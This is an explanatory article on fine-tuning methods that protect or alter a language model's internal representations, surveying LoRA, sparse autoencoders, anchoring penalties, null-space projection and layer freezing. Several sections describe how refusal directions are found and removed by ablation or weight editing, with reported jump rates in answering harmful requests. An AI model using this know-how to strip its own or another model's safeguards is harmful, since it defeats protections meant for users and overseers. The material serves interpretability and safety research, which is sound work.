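# Choosing which internal representations fine-tuning may change and which it must preserve

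## What does it mean to change one representation and preserve another?

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a neural network after its main training, usually on a far smaller set of examples. A general language model may be fine-tuned to work with legal contracts, for example, or to refuse dangerous requests. The examples cover only a narrow slice of the network's abilities, but training adjusts numbers that the network uses for almost everything, so unrelated abilities tend to get worse. In *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest*, Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, to follow instructions better. Its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.5% to 27.6%.

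One family of methods tries to limit this damage by protecting some of the network's internal representations. The researcher chooses which ones to protect, then trains the network in a way that keeps those fixed and lets the others change.

### Layers, hidden states and fine-tuning

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a table of numbers called a weight matrix, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The vector a layer computes for an input is called a hidden state, or activation. Hidden states differ with every input, even though the network uses the same weights each time. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a hidden state for each token at each layer. A representation is the way hidden states encode information.

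In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, an attention block first brings in information from other tokens and adds its output to the hidden state, then a feed-forward block processes each token separately and adds its own output. The running sum is called the residual stream. Anything an early layer adds to it can reach every later layer, so a change in that layer's output can affect all of them.

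Full fine-tuning may alter every weight. A matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + ΔW, and the training procedure chooses ΔW to lower the task loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the new examples. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make this cheaper, leaves W₀ alone and trains a small correction beside it:

h = W₀x + BAx

Here x is the layer's input and h its output. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with r much smaller than both d and k. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. On GPT-3, whose matrices had a full rank as high as 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that an r of one or two could be enough.

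LoRA freezes the original weights W₀, but this does not guarantee that the model's representations are preserved. The adapted model computes with W₀ + BA, and the added term BA can write in whatever directions help with the task. LoRA limits how many directions the change spans but does not control which ones. The loss of trivia knowledge described above happened under LoRA.

### Features as directions

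A hidden state in a large model has thousands of coordinates, and a single coordinate rarely means anything on its own. Most of the methods in this field assume that a feature, such as "this text is in French", corresponds at least roughly to a direction, a unit vector v in the space of hidden states. The dot product v·h is then the reading along that direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, start from an additive model in which the hidden state is a weighted sum of feature directions:

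h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Each fᵢ is the strength of a feature on this input, and each wᵢ is its direction. If all the directions were unit vectors at right angles to each other, the reading along w₁ would equal f₁ exactly. But a space of m dimensions has room for only m such directions, and a network may need many more features. Some directions then overlap, and the reading along w₁ is f₁ plus interference, which consists of f₂(w₁·w₂) and a similar term for every other overlapping feature present.

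Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained on synthetic data, including one with five features and only two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When the features were sparse, meaning zero on most inputs, it represented all five. The resulting interference was tolerable because overlapping features seldom occurred together.

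How well a packed feature can be recovered depends on the kind of readout. In the simplest case that Shi and colleagues discuss, two sparse features share one dimension. As the features grow rarer, a readout with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. This is a problem for preservation methods, many of which protect linear readings. Holding the reading along a direction fixed means fixing a mixture of the feature the direction is named after and other features.

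A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the usual tool for pulling the mixture apart. It is a separate network, trained on the hidden states of a model whose own weights stay frozen. An encoder turns a hidden state h into a long list of activation strengths a, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ is a nonlinearity that can set entries to zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖a‖₁, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second encourages the use of few entries. Each entry is called a latent and has a direction in the decoder's dictionary. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times larger than the hidden state. They also note that some latents can fail to activate at all, broad latents can absorb narrower ones, and reconstruction errors can build up when the rebuilt state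 replaces the real one.

Latents may not be the model's own features. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A latent with a convincing label is therefore only a candidate for protection, and someone still has to show that the network uses it.

### The general problem

With these terms in place, the task common to all the methods fits on two lines:

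minimise L_task(θ)
subject to ‖P(h_new(x) − h_old(x))‖ ≤ ε for every x in S

θ stands for the weights and L_task for the task loss. For an input x, h_old(x) is the hidden state in the original model and h_new(x) the hidden state at the same place in the model under training. P is a matrix that picks out the protected directions. For perpendicular unit vectors v₁ to v_k it equals v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ, and with P equal to the identity matrix it protects the whole state. S is the set of protected inputs, and ε is the drift that the researcher will tolerate.

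In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) state a problem of the same form for a model's outputs. They point out that it covers removing an ability as well as adding one, with only the task loss differing between the two cases. Their bound applies to the average drift over the protected inputs. This is weaker than a bound on each input, because the average can stay low while the outputs for a few inputs change a lot.

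The formula leaves P, S and ε open, and much of the disagreement between methods is about how to fill them in.

In *Fora*, Zhou and Xie (2026) compared two sources for P: the input directions that a weight matrix amplifies most, and the directions along which hidden states vary most while the model is using the ability to be kept. They taught Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to convert sentences into logical form while trying to preserve its ability to translate. They measured translation by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 4.35 in the original model to 4.39 when they protected the directions in use, and to 4.86 when they protected the most amplified directions, which was no better than fine-tuning with no protection. Accuracy on the new task was the same.

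Protecting more directions does not always preserve more of a model's abilities. Kowsar and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to recognise aircraft, and tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images. It scored 72.0% when they protected only the 128 most active SAE latents outside the task, and 66.4% when they protected every latent outside the task. Careful selection had almost no advantage on Llama-3.1-8B, where the chosen latents averaged 22.6% on three knowledge tests and a random set averaged 22.1%, so the image result may not carry over to language models.

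A bound applies only to the inputs in S. Xiao and colleagues used 256 passages of web text to stand for a model's general abilities. Kowsar and colleagues used the new task's own inputs, which requires no extra inputs but tests the protected latents only in the contexts found in that task. This limitation is serious for safety because a harmful request may look unlike any input in S.

**How strict.** A hard constraint rules out any solution that breaks the bound. A penalty moves the drift into the loss instead:

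L_task(θ) + λ · average over S of ‖P(h_new(x) − h_old(x))‖²

Anchoring penalizes squared drift during training, and the coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. It is popular because it needs no special training procedure. But λ does not determine ε, and Xiao and colleagues note that the researcher learns the actual drift only after training.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example in which no penalty coefficient λ works. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is x = arcsin ε. Minimising the penalised objective cos x + λ sin x gives x = π/2 for any λ below 1, which breaks the bound, and x = 0 for any λ above 1, which satisfies the bound but leaves cos x higher than necessary. At λ = 1 the two endpoints tie. Even when a suitable coefficient exists, finding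 it can take repeated training. In an experiment that required half of a network's weights to be zero, the search took seven training runs. Ramirez and colleagues still accept penalties for soft preferences, and they concede that a constraint met on training data may fail on new data.

A stricter constraint also helps only if it restricts the right thing. Kowsar and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the gradients, a penalty on the part of a weight update outside chosen task directions approaches a hard projection as its coefficient grows. In the aircraft experiment, plain LoRA kept 53.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the soft penalty alone kept 66.3%, and the hard projection kept only 43.8%. This result doesn't count against hard constraints in general, because the projection restricted where the weight update could write but left the readings of the protected latents free to change. Those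 latents overlap with the task directions, so an update entirely inside the permitted subspace could still change those readings.

### Fixed weights and fixed representations

The bound in the general problem is on hidden states, while training changes weights, and holding one of these still does not hold the other. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, separate the two sources of drift. Suppose a layer's weights go from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW and its input goes from h to h + Δh. Before any nonlinearity, the output changes by

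W₀Δh + ΔW h + ΔWΔh

The first term comes from the changed input, the second from the changed weights, and the third from both together. The third term is small when both changes are small. Freezing the layer sets ΔW to zero, which removes the last two terms. The first remains, so a frozen layer's output still changes when an earlier layer changes its input.

Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, tested this in an image network by freezing 70% of its neurons and training the rest to read digits. In one version, Aguilar also cut the connections from trainable neurons to frozen ones, so training could not disturb the frozen neurons' inputs. In that version, the network kept 57.3% accuracy on its old task when the frozen neurons were those that contributed most. When the connections were left in place, freezing those same neurons preserved less than freezing a random selection. Transformers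 resemble the version with the connections left in place, because frozen neurons read a residual stream that other parts of the network keep rewriting.

Weights can also change without changing the output for a given input. Suppose we add (1, −1) to the row of weights that produces one output number. For the input (1, 1), that output changes by 1 − 1 = 0, but for the input (1, 0) it changes by 1. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) gives the condition for a collection of inputs. If the rows of a matrix H are the hidden states to protect and ΔW is the change to the layer's weights, the layer's outputs on those states stay the same when HΔWᵀ = 0. Null-space projection adjusts an update to meet this condition, at least approximately.

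The guarantee holds only while the layer receives those same hidden states. Peng and colleagues argue that an anchor on activations has the opposite weakness. It can keep Δh near zero on the reference inputs while ΔW stays large. The output for an unfamiliar input h′ then drifts by ΔW h′, which the anchor never measured.

### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows how the choices differ. Suppose a hidden state is (2, 1) in the original model and unconstrained fine-tuning would move it to (2.5, 3). Fine-tuning must preserve the first coordinate but may change the second.

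An anchor on the whole state penalizes the full squared distance, 0.5² + 2² = 4.25, of which 4 comes from movement in the coordinate that was supposed to be free. An anchor on the protected coordinate alone penalizes 0.5² = 0.25. A hard projection removes the movement in the protected coordinate and keeps the rest, which gives (2, 3).

Suppose the task loss is the squared distance from (2.5, 3), and a penalty with coefficient λ anchors the first coordinate at 2. At the minimum, that coordinate drifts from its anchor by 0.5/(1 + λ), so λ = 4 leaves a drift of 0.1. If the task optimum for the first coordinate were 3 instead of 2.5, the same λ would leave a drift of 0.2. The coefficient sets the trade-off between task loss and drift, but the amount of drift also depends on how far the task optimum is from the anchor.

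Suppose there is also a feature that nobody listed, along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Its reading in the original state is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

| Method | New state | Drift in protected coordinate | Unlisted reading (originally 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | (2.5, 3) | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Anchor on whole state, λ = 4 | (2.1, 1.4) | 0.1 | 2.38 |
| Anchor on protected coordinate, λ = 4 | (2.1, 3) | 0.1 | 3.66 |
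| Hard projection | (2, 3) | 0 | 3.6 |

The whole-state anchor prevents four fifths of the wanted change in the second coordinate but keeps the unlisted feature fairly steady. The hard projection keeps the first coordinate exactly fixed, but the unlisted reading rises by 80%. No setting of P can move the second coordinate to 3 while keeping the first at 2 and the unlisted reading unchanged, because the unlisted direction is entangled with the free one, meaning that the two overlap.

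In one respect, the example makes every method look better than it would in real training, because it moves a single hidden state directly. Real training moves weights, and each weight affects the hidden states of many inputs at once.

### Three tests of precision

A claim that some method changed one representation and preserved another needs three separate checks.

Retention figures mean little without a measure of how well the model learned the new task, because a model that learns nothing also forgets nothing. In the instruction-following experiment of Kowsar and colleagues, LoRA-Null, an adapter designed to avoid disturbing existing knowledge, kept 47.0% on TriviaQA, while plain LoRA kept 27.6%. But on MT-Bench, which grades instruction-following from 1 to 10, LoRA-Null scored 3.5, compared with 5.8 for plain LoRA. Much of its better retention came with a failure to learn the new task.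 For this reason, Aguilar reports both retention and acquisition.

A check that the protected part was preserved should use inputs that the method did not use to enforce its bound, and should report the result for each item. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on a sequence of tasks. They found that a penalty on movement within a subspace and a projection both raised average retention, but the average hid trade-offs between old tasks. Training on old examples alongside the new ones protected both old tasks more consistently.

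**Did anything unlisted change?** Such a change is collateral, and whether it is detected depends on the measure used. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) anchored the whole final hidden state of CLIP while training it to classify photographs. A standard measure of overall geometric similarity was 1.00, the maximum, but an SAE trained on the original model showed an overlap of only 0.67 between the features active before and after fine-tuning. A penalty on individual SAE features raised the overlap to 0.78, and fine-tuning without any anchor left it at 0.19.

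Some of that turnover may come from the SAE itself, which keeps a fixed number of latents per image, so a slight shift can swap one weak latent for another. The feature penalty also improved accuracy only slightly over the whole-state anchor, averaging 64.6% rather than 64.5% on four separately collected image sets that differ from the training photographs, including one of sketches. A change in features is therefore a reason to check for a change in behaviour, but that check can never be complete, because there will always be something else that nobody thought to protect.

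## How do researchers find the representations that matter?

Before a method can protect or block anything, researchers have to specify the matrix P from the general problem, which in practice means listing directions, latents or layers. One way is to fine-tune a model without protection and see which representations change. Another is to look for the representations that produce a particular behaviour, whether or not fine-tuning changes them. The two approaches can pick out quite different parts of a model.

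### Measuring what fine-tuning changed

The simplest measurement runs the same text through the original and the fine-tuned model and compares the two hidden states for each token. Their cosine similarity is

cos(h_old, h_new) = (h_old · h_new) / (‖h_old‖ ‖h_new‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A single large, unchanged coordinate can keep it high even when smaller ones change. If fine-tuning turns (10, 1) into (10, −1), the second coordinate changes sign, but the similarity is still 0.98.

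Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the arrangement of many hidden states at once. Put the original model's hidden states for n inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the fine-tuned model's in Y, then subtract each column's mean. In the linear version, which *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses to track drift during fine-tuning,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

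where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating all the hidden states together, or rescaling them, leaves the score unchanged. According to *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), this makes CKA suitable for comparing separately trained models, whose coordinates do not correspond, though it cannot identify which features two models share. For preservation the same property is a blind spot. A rotation of the whole space would leave CKA at 1 while changing the reading along almost every protected direction.

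CKA is more useful for narrowing the search to certain layers. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) found that the early layers of fine-tuned translation models stayed almost perfectly aligned with those of the original model.

An SAE trained on the original model offers a finer comparison. Its unexplained variance is

Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h and h̄ is the average hidden state. The value is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for a reconstruction no better than always guessing the average. If it rises after fine-tuning, the new hidden states contain something that the old dictionary cannot express.

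Fine-tuning can also recombine old features without adding new ones, and latent overlap detects this better. If A is the set of latents active before fine-tuning and B is the set active afterwards, their Jaccard overlap is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. If 50 latents are active each time and 30 are the same, the overlap is 30/70, or about 0.43. This measure ignores how strongly each latent fires, so some researchers instead use the cosine similarity between the activation strengths before and after fine-tuning.

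Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied cosine similarity to both hidden states and latents. The model was Gemma 3 1B, a small language model with 26 layers, and Chopra fine-tuned all its weights separately on four tasks. Three of the tasks had 2,000 training examples and the fourth, calling software tools, had only 50. The SAEs came from the original model and stayed frozen. These are the similarities at the end of training, measured on held-out examples with the largest SAE:

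| Task | Hidden states, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Hidden states, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The hidden states stayed nearly parallel while the latents diverged, especially in the late layer. But a cosine similarity of 0.96 reflects a larger change than it appears to, since two vectors of equal length would differ by 28% of that length. Some of the latents' divergence may also come from the SAE itself, as with the turnover of CLIP's features. Comparing it with the divergence caused by random shifts of the same size in the hidden states would show how much.

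Chopra also looked for the directions in which hidden states had moved most. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 78.7% of the variance in the changes caused by inference training. At layer 22, the leading direction accounted for only 32.6%, so a few directions would capture much less of the change there.

Chopra concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly disrupts early layers, because it produced 30 disrupted latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. This evidence is weak because the procedure lists ten latents for each unusual direction of change, so the counts reflect only three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The table is evidence against this conclusion, since latents at layer 7 diverged slightly less under safety training than under inference or arithmetic training.

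Narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's hidden states even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned to give bad advice or to keep a word secret in a guessing game. The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in middle-layer hidden states at each of the first five token positions. When they added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's hidden states as it answered neutral prompts, its answers came to resemble the fine-tuning data.

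They then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of each model's training. With five queries to the models, the agent identified the broad objective in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 queries but no access to the activation differences identified it in 39%.

Minder and colleagues tested whether the shift affected performance by replacing each fine-tuned hidden state's component along the shift with the original model's component. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models, so the shift had been helping with the task. On ordinary web text the loss fell in two of the three, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting.

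Such a shift is a natural candidate for blocking, and researchers can find it without the fine-tuning data. But it may be much harder to find in models trained on varied data. Even mixing in one part web text for every ten parts fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, although it also weakened the learning of false facts, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B. Broad training for chat left few or no traces.

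### Difference in means and the refusal direction

When the behaviour is known in advance, the most direct approach is to compare prompts that trigger it with prompts that do not. Difference in means takes the average hidden state on each set and subtracts:

r = (average of h over harmful prompts) − (average of h over harmless prompts)

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used this formula to find the refusal direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed each average from 128 prompts and obtained one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position in the fixed text between the user's instruction and the model's answer. They then ran a causal test of each candidate on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept the one that best controlled refusal with little other change in behaviour.

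The test has two halves. With r̂ as the unit vector along r, removing the direction means computing

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

for every token at every layer, so that the reading along r̂ is always zero. Adding it means computing h′ = h + r at the layer where the vector was found. Removal shows whether the model needs the direction in order to refuse, and addition shows whether the direction is enough to cause a refusal. Arditi and colleagues found both effects. After they added the vector, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

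Researchers can also remove the direction r̂ permanently by replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, which has the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs. On 159 harmful requests, this edit raised the share that Qwen 7B answered from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B with its default system prompt, the share rose from zero to 22.6%. Without that prompt, the edited model answered 79.9%.

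Removal can also alter the hidden states for harmless prompts. If the average reading is 5 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones, removal sets both to 0. Difference in means also picks up any other difference between the two sets of prompts, so if the harmful prompts happened to be longer, the vector would partly encode length.

### Scoring latents

SAE latents allow the same kind of comparison, one latent at a time. The simplest contrast score for latent i is

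c_i = (average activation on set A) − (average activation on set B)

and the researcher keeps the latents with the highest scores. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, used a variant that counts how often a latent fires and ignores how strongly. A latent active on 90% of refused prompts and 10% of answered ones scores 0.8. They included only harmful prompts that the model had refused and benign prompts that it had answered, because mistakes of either kind would blur the comparison. For steering, they averaged the dictionary directions of the ten best latents. Smaller sets gave unstable results and larger ones brought in noise.

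The quality of the dictionary limits the quality of the ranking. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, varied the number of latents from about 4,000 to 64,000. They trained four models on facts about invented authors, then tried to suppress the facts about one author without affecting the rest. For each author, they ranked latents by average activation on that author's forget set minus average activation on the retain set. They then weakened the top 50 to 500 latents while the model ran. The highest-scoring latent kept about 2% of its activation, and lower-scoring ones kept more.

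They measured selectivity as the increase in loss on the forget set divided by the increase in loss on the retain set, so a value of 1 means equal damage to both. Among the 2,048 latents with the highest contrast scores, they also measured the Jaccard overlap between those active on the forget set and those active on the retain set.

| Model | Selectivity, 4K latents | Selectivity, 64K latents | Overlap, 4K | Overlap, 64K |
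|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 | 0.885 | 0.995 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 | 0.972 | 0.455 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 | 0.899 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 | 0.909 | 0.739 |

A larger dictionary helped the two largest models a great deal, but not the smallest. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary helps when it splits mixed latents into separate ones for forgetting and retaining. The overlap figures mostly fit this, but in Llama, overlap rose from 0.909 to 0.953 when the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 16,000 latents, while selectivity also rose, from 3.08 to 4.35.

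Reconstruction error may be part of the explanation. The intervention passes the whole hidden state through the SAE, so any reconstruction error adds to the loss on both sets and moves selectivity towards 1. If larger dictionaries reconstruct hidden states better, they could improve selectivity even without a better choice of latents. Selectivity is also a ratio, so a tiny effect on both sets can score as well as a large one. Layer choice also mattered, but no layer was consistently best across models.

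Dictionary size also affects measurements of collateral change. In Chopra's study, a language model sorted the disrupted latents by subject. When the study examined layer 22 of a model fine-tuned on tool calls, the sorting model judged 17 of 40 latents irrelevant to any of the fine-tuned model's functions with the smallest SAE, but only 6 of 50 with the largest. A count of unrelated features disturbed by fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret without the dictionary size.

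### Why a readable feature may not be causal

A contrast score depends only on when a latent is active, so it doesn't establish whether the model uses that latent. Suppose a network stores the same fact in two coordinates, but its later layers read only the first. A probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, could recover the fact perfectly from the second coordinate. Yet changing that coordinate would not affect the output, so protecting it would preserve nothing useful. Similarly, even a large change to a coordinate during fine-tuning has no effect on the output if no later layer reads it.

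*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the layers that fine-tuning changes most are the ones that matter most. Li, Sen and colleagues fine-tuned four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on six datasets covering sentiment, translation and question answering. For each layer, they measured how far attention patterns had shifted and how much better the hidden state predicted the right answer.

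They estimated importance with gradients. Suppose x is a normal input and x′ is the same input with the informative words masked. For a connection from one component of the network to a later one, the score is

S = | average of ∇L · (a(x) − a(x′)) |

Here a is the activation at the receiving end of a connection, and L measures the model's preference for the right answer. The gradient ∇L is the rate at which L changes with the activation, and the bracket is how far the activation moves when the informative words disappear. Their product approximates the effect of corrupting that connection, so the researchers can score every connection without a separate experiment for each.

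The 400 highest-scoring connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of the original performance. Because the score is an approximation, Li and colleagues checked it by replacing the selected activations with those from the masked input, which did far more damage than doing the same to random connections. The important components clustered in certain layers, which were largely different from the layers that had changed most. The study measured importance for the new task, so it does not show where the old abilities are, but it is evidence against using the amount of change as a guide to what a model relies on.

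Researchers usually screen representations by their activity, then test them by intervention. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied this method to emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. The researchers steered GPT-4o with candidate latents and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding these latents made the original model misbehave, and subtracting them reduced misbehaviour in models that fine-tuning had misaligned.

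An intervention also needs a fair control. Researchers often use a random direction, but Minder and colleagues point out that the model's later layers may barely use it, which makes almost any chosen direction look important by comparison. For a more demanding control, they used the difference between two of the model's own hidden states, taken at random positions in chat text.

### Activations for detection, gradients for intervention

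*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compares ways of building one direction for a concept chosen in advance, across 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The examples come in pairs, such as the same sentence continued with "she" and with "he". One method averages the difference between the hidden states for the two words. Another averages the difference between two gradients, which measure how a small change in the hidden state would alter the model's loss on each word. A variant of the gradient method uses gradients with respect to the weights and intervenes by changing the weights.

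The researchers gave each direction two scores. The detection score measures how well the direction's reading separates examples of the concept from other text. The intervention score measures how much adding or subtracting the direction changes the probability of the target word. They limited the strength of each intervention so that a general language-modelling score stayed within 1% of its original value.

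One of the tasks asks the model to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. The scores for Qwen-3.5-2B were:

| Method | Detection (out of 100) | Change in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 100.0 | 0.5 |
| Single SAE latent | 99.9 | 4.2 |
| Mean difference in hidden states | 100.0 | 19.8 |
| Mean difference in hidden-state gradients | 99.0 | 40.0 |
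| Mean difference in weight gradients | 99.5 | 49.0 |

All five methods detected the right name almost perfectly, but their effects on the model's prediction differed by a factor of about 100. Across all tasks and models, mean differences in hidden states worked best for detection, while mean differences in weight gradients worked best for intervention. With a well-chosen layer, hidden-state gradients were about twice as effective for intervention as the hidden states themselves. SAE latents had the weakest average effect of the main methods, at 5 percentage points.

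One exception was gender in Mistral-7B, where the mean difference in hidden states moved the probability by 37.6 points, compared with 24.9 for the mean difference in weight gradients.

Timing explains some of the gap. Two sentences that differ only in the target word have identical hidden states until that word appears, so a method based on hidden states must learn its direction after the word, while an intervention has to act before it. Choosing SAE latents from the earlier position raised their average effect only from 5 to 7.5 points, but they remained far behind the gradient methods.

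Drechsel and Herbold measured effects on a single word and did not use the directions to constrain fine-tuning. Their results still give a reason to use different directions for monitoring and for constraining fine-tuning. A direction found from hidden states may work well for monitoring whether a concept is present, but a penalty on that direction could still let the behaviour change.

### More than one refusal direction

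Gradients can also be used to search for a direction directly. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started from a random vector r and adjusted it to minimise

L = λ_abl L_abl + λ_add L_add + λ_ret L_ret

The model's weights stay frozen. L_abl is low when removing r makes the model answer harmful requests, and L_add is low when adding r makes it refuse harmless ones. L_ret penalises any change in the model's answers to harmless requests when r is removed, which makes preservation part of the search.

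Removing a model's refusal direction lowers its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The drop was smaller when the direction was found by optimisation rather than by difference in means. Qwen 2.5 14B's score fell from 70.8 to 63.3 with the difference-in-means direction, but only to 67.9 with the optimised one. Averaged over seven models, the optimised direction reduced the loss by 40%.

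Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They searched for perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ negative

controls refusal. Such a region is a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although some directions within a cone worked less well as its dimension grew. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family supported higher-dimensional cones.

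This is compatible with the earlier finding, since removing one direction can be enough to switch refusal off even if other directions can do the same. But if the matrix P is built from the difference in means alone, fine-tuning can still weaken refusal along the other directions.

Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that assume the model has a body. The cosine similarity between their directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests. But removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, while the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues attributed this pattern to a shared core of SAE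 latents, with further latents specific to each kind of refusal.

Perpendicular directions can be treated as separate controls within a single hidden state, but not necessarily across layers. If r · v = 0, removing v from a hidden state leaves its reading along r unchanged, but a later layer can use the reading along v to change the reading along r. Suppose a hidden state has a reading of 2 along v and 1 along r, and the next layer adds half the reading along v to the reading along r. The reading along r becomes 2, but if someone removes v first, it stays at 1.

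Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then removed each in turn while the model processed harmful prompts. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the hidden state's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined. They added a penalty for violations to their search and found several refusal directions that came close to this standard. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together bypassed refusal more often, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement, which is some evidence that the independent directions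 act through different mechanisms.

The search could have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal, because the researchers optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction. They also could not rule out further regions that control refusal.

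## What do frozen layers and anchored activations preserve?

The coarsest way to protect a model is to freeze some layers and train the rest, which requires no search for directions or latents. Finer methods instead penalize changes to weights, hidden states or individual SAE latents. Penalizing changes to hidden states rather than weights has usually helped, but narrowing the penalty from whole hidden states to individual latents has so far added much less.

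### Freezing layers

The effect of freezing layers depends on where they are. If a researcher freezes the embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token) and the ten lowest layers, every hidden state up to the tenth layer stays identical for every possible input, because nothing that feeds those layers can change. In the terms of the general problem, ε is 0 and S contains everything, but only for those layers. Freezing only middle layers doesn't guarantee that their hidden states stay the same, because training can still change their inputs.

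*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) froze the lower layers to stop multilingual models from answering in the wrong language. When the instructions were in English and the question was in another language, Qwen-3-32B scored 60.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but only 8.4% of its responses were in the intended language. The researchers compared hidden states for the same prompt in English and in five other languages. The similarity rose sharply in the early layers, stayed high in the middle and declined in the last few, which suggested that the last layers control the output language. Training only those layers, which contain 3% to 5% of the parameters, raised the share of answers in the right language from below 20% to above 98% without reducing task accuracy, and full fine-tuning did no better.

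This approach suits output language unusually well because the behaviour that needed changing sits at the end of the network, but it may not suit other abilities as well. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) describes an earlier proposal to freeze the bottom layers for a different reason: they hold most of a model's alignment with its tasks, which the first training steps disrupt.

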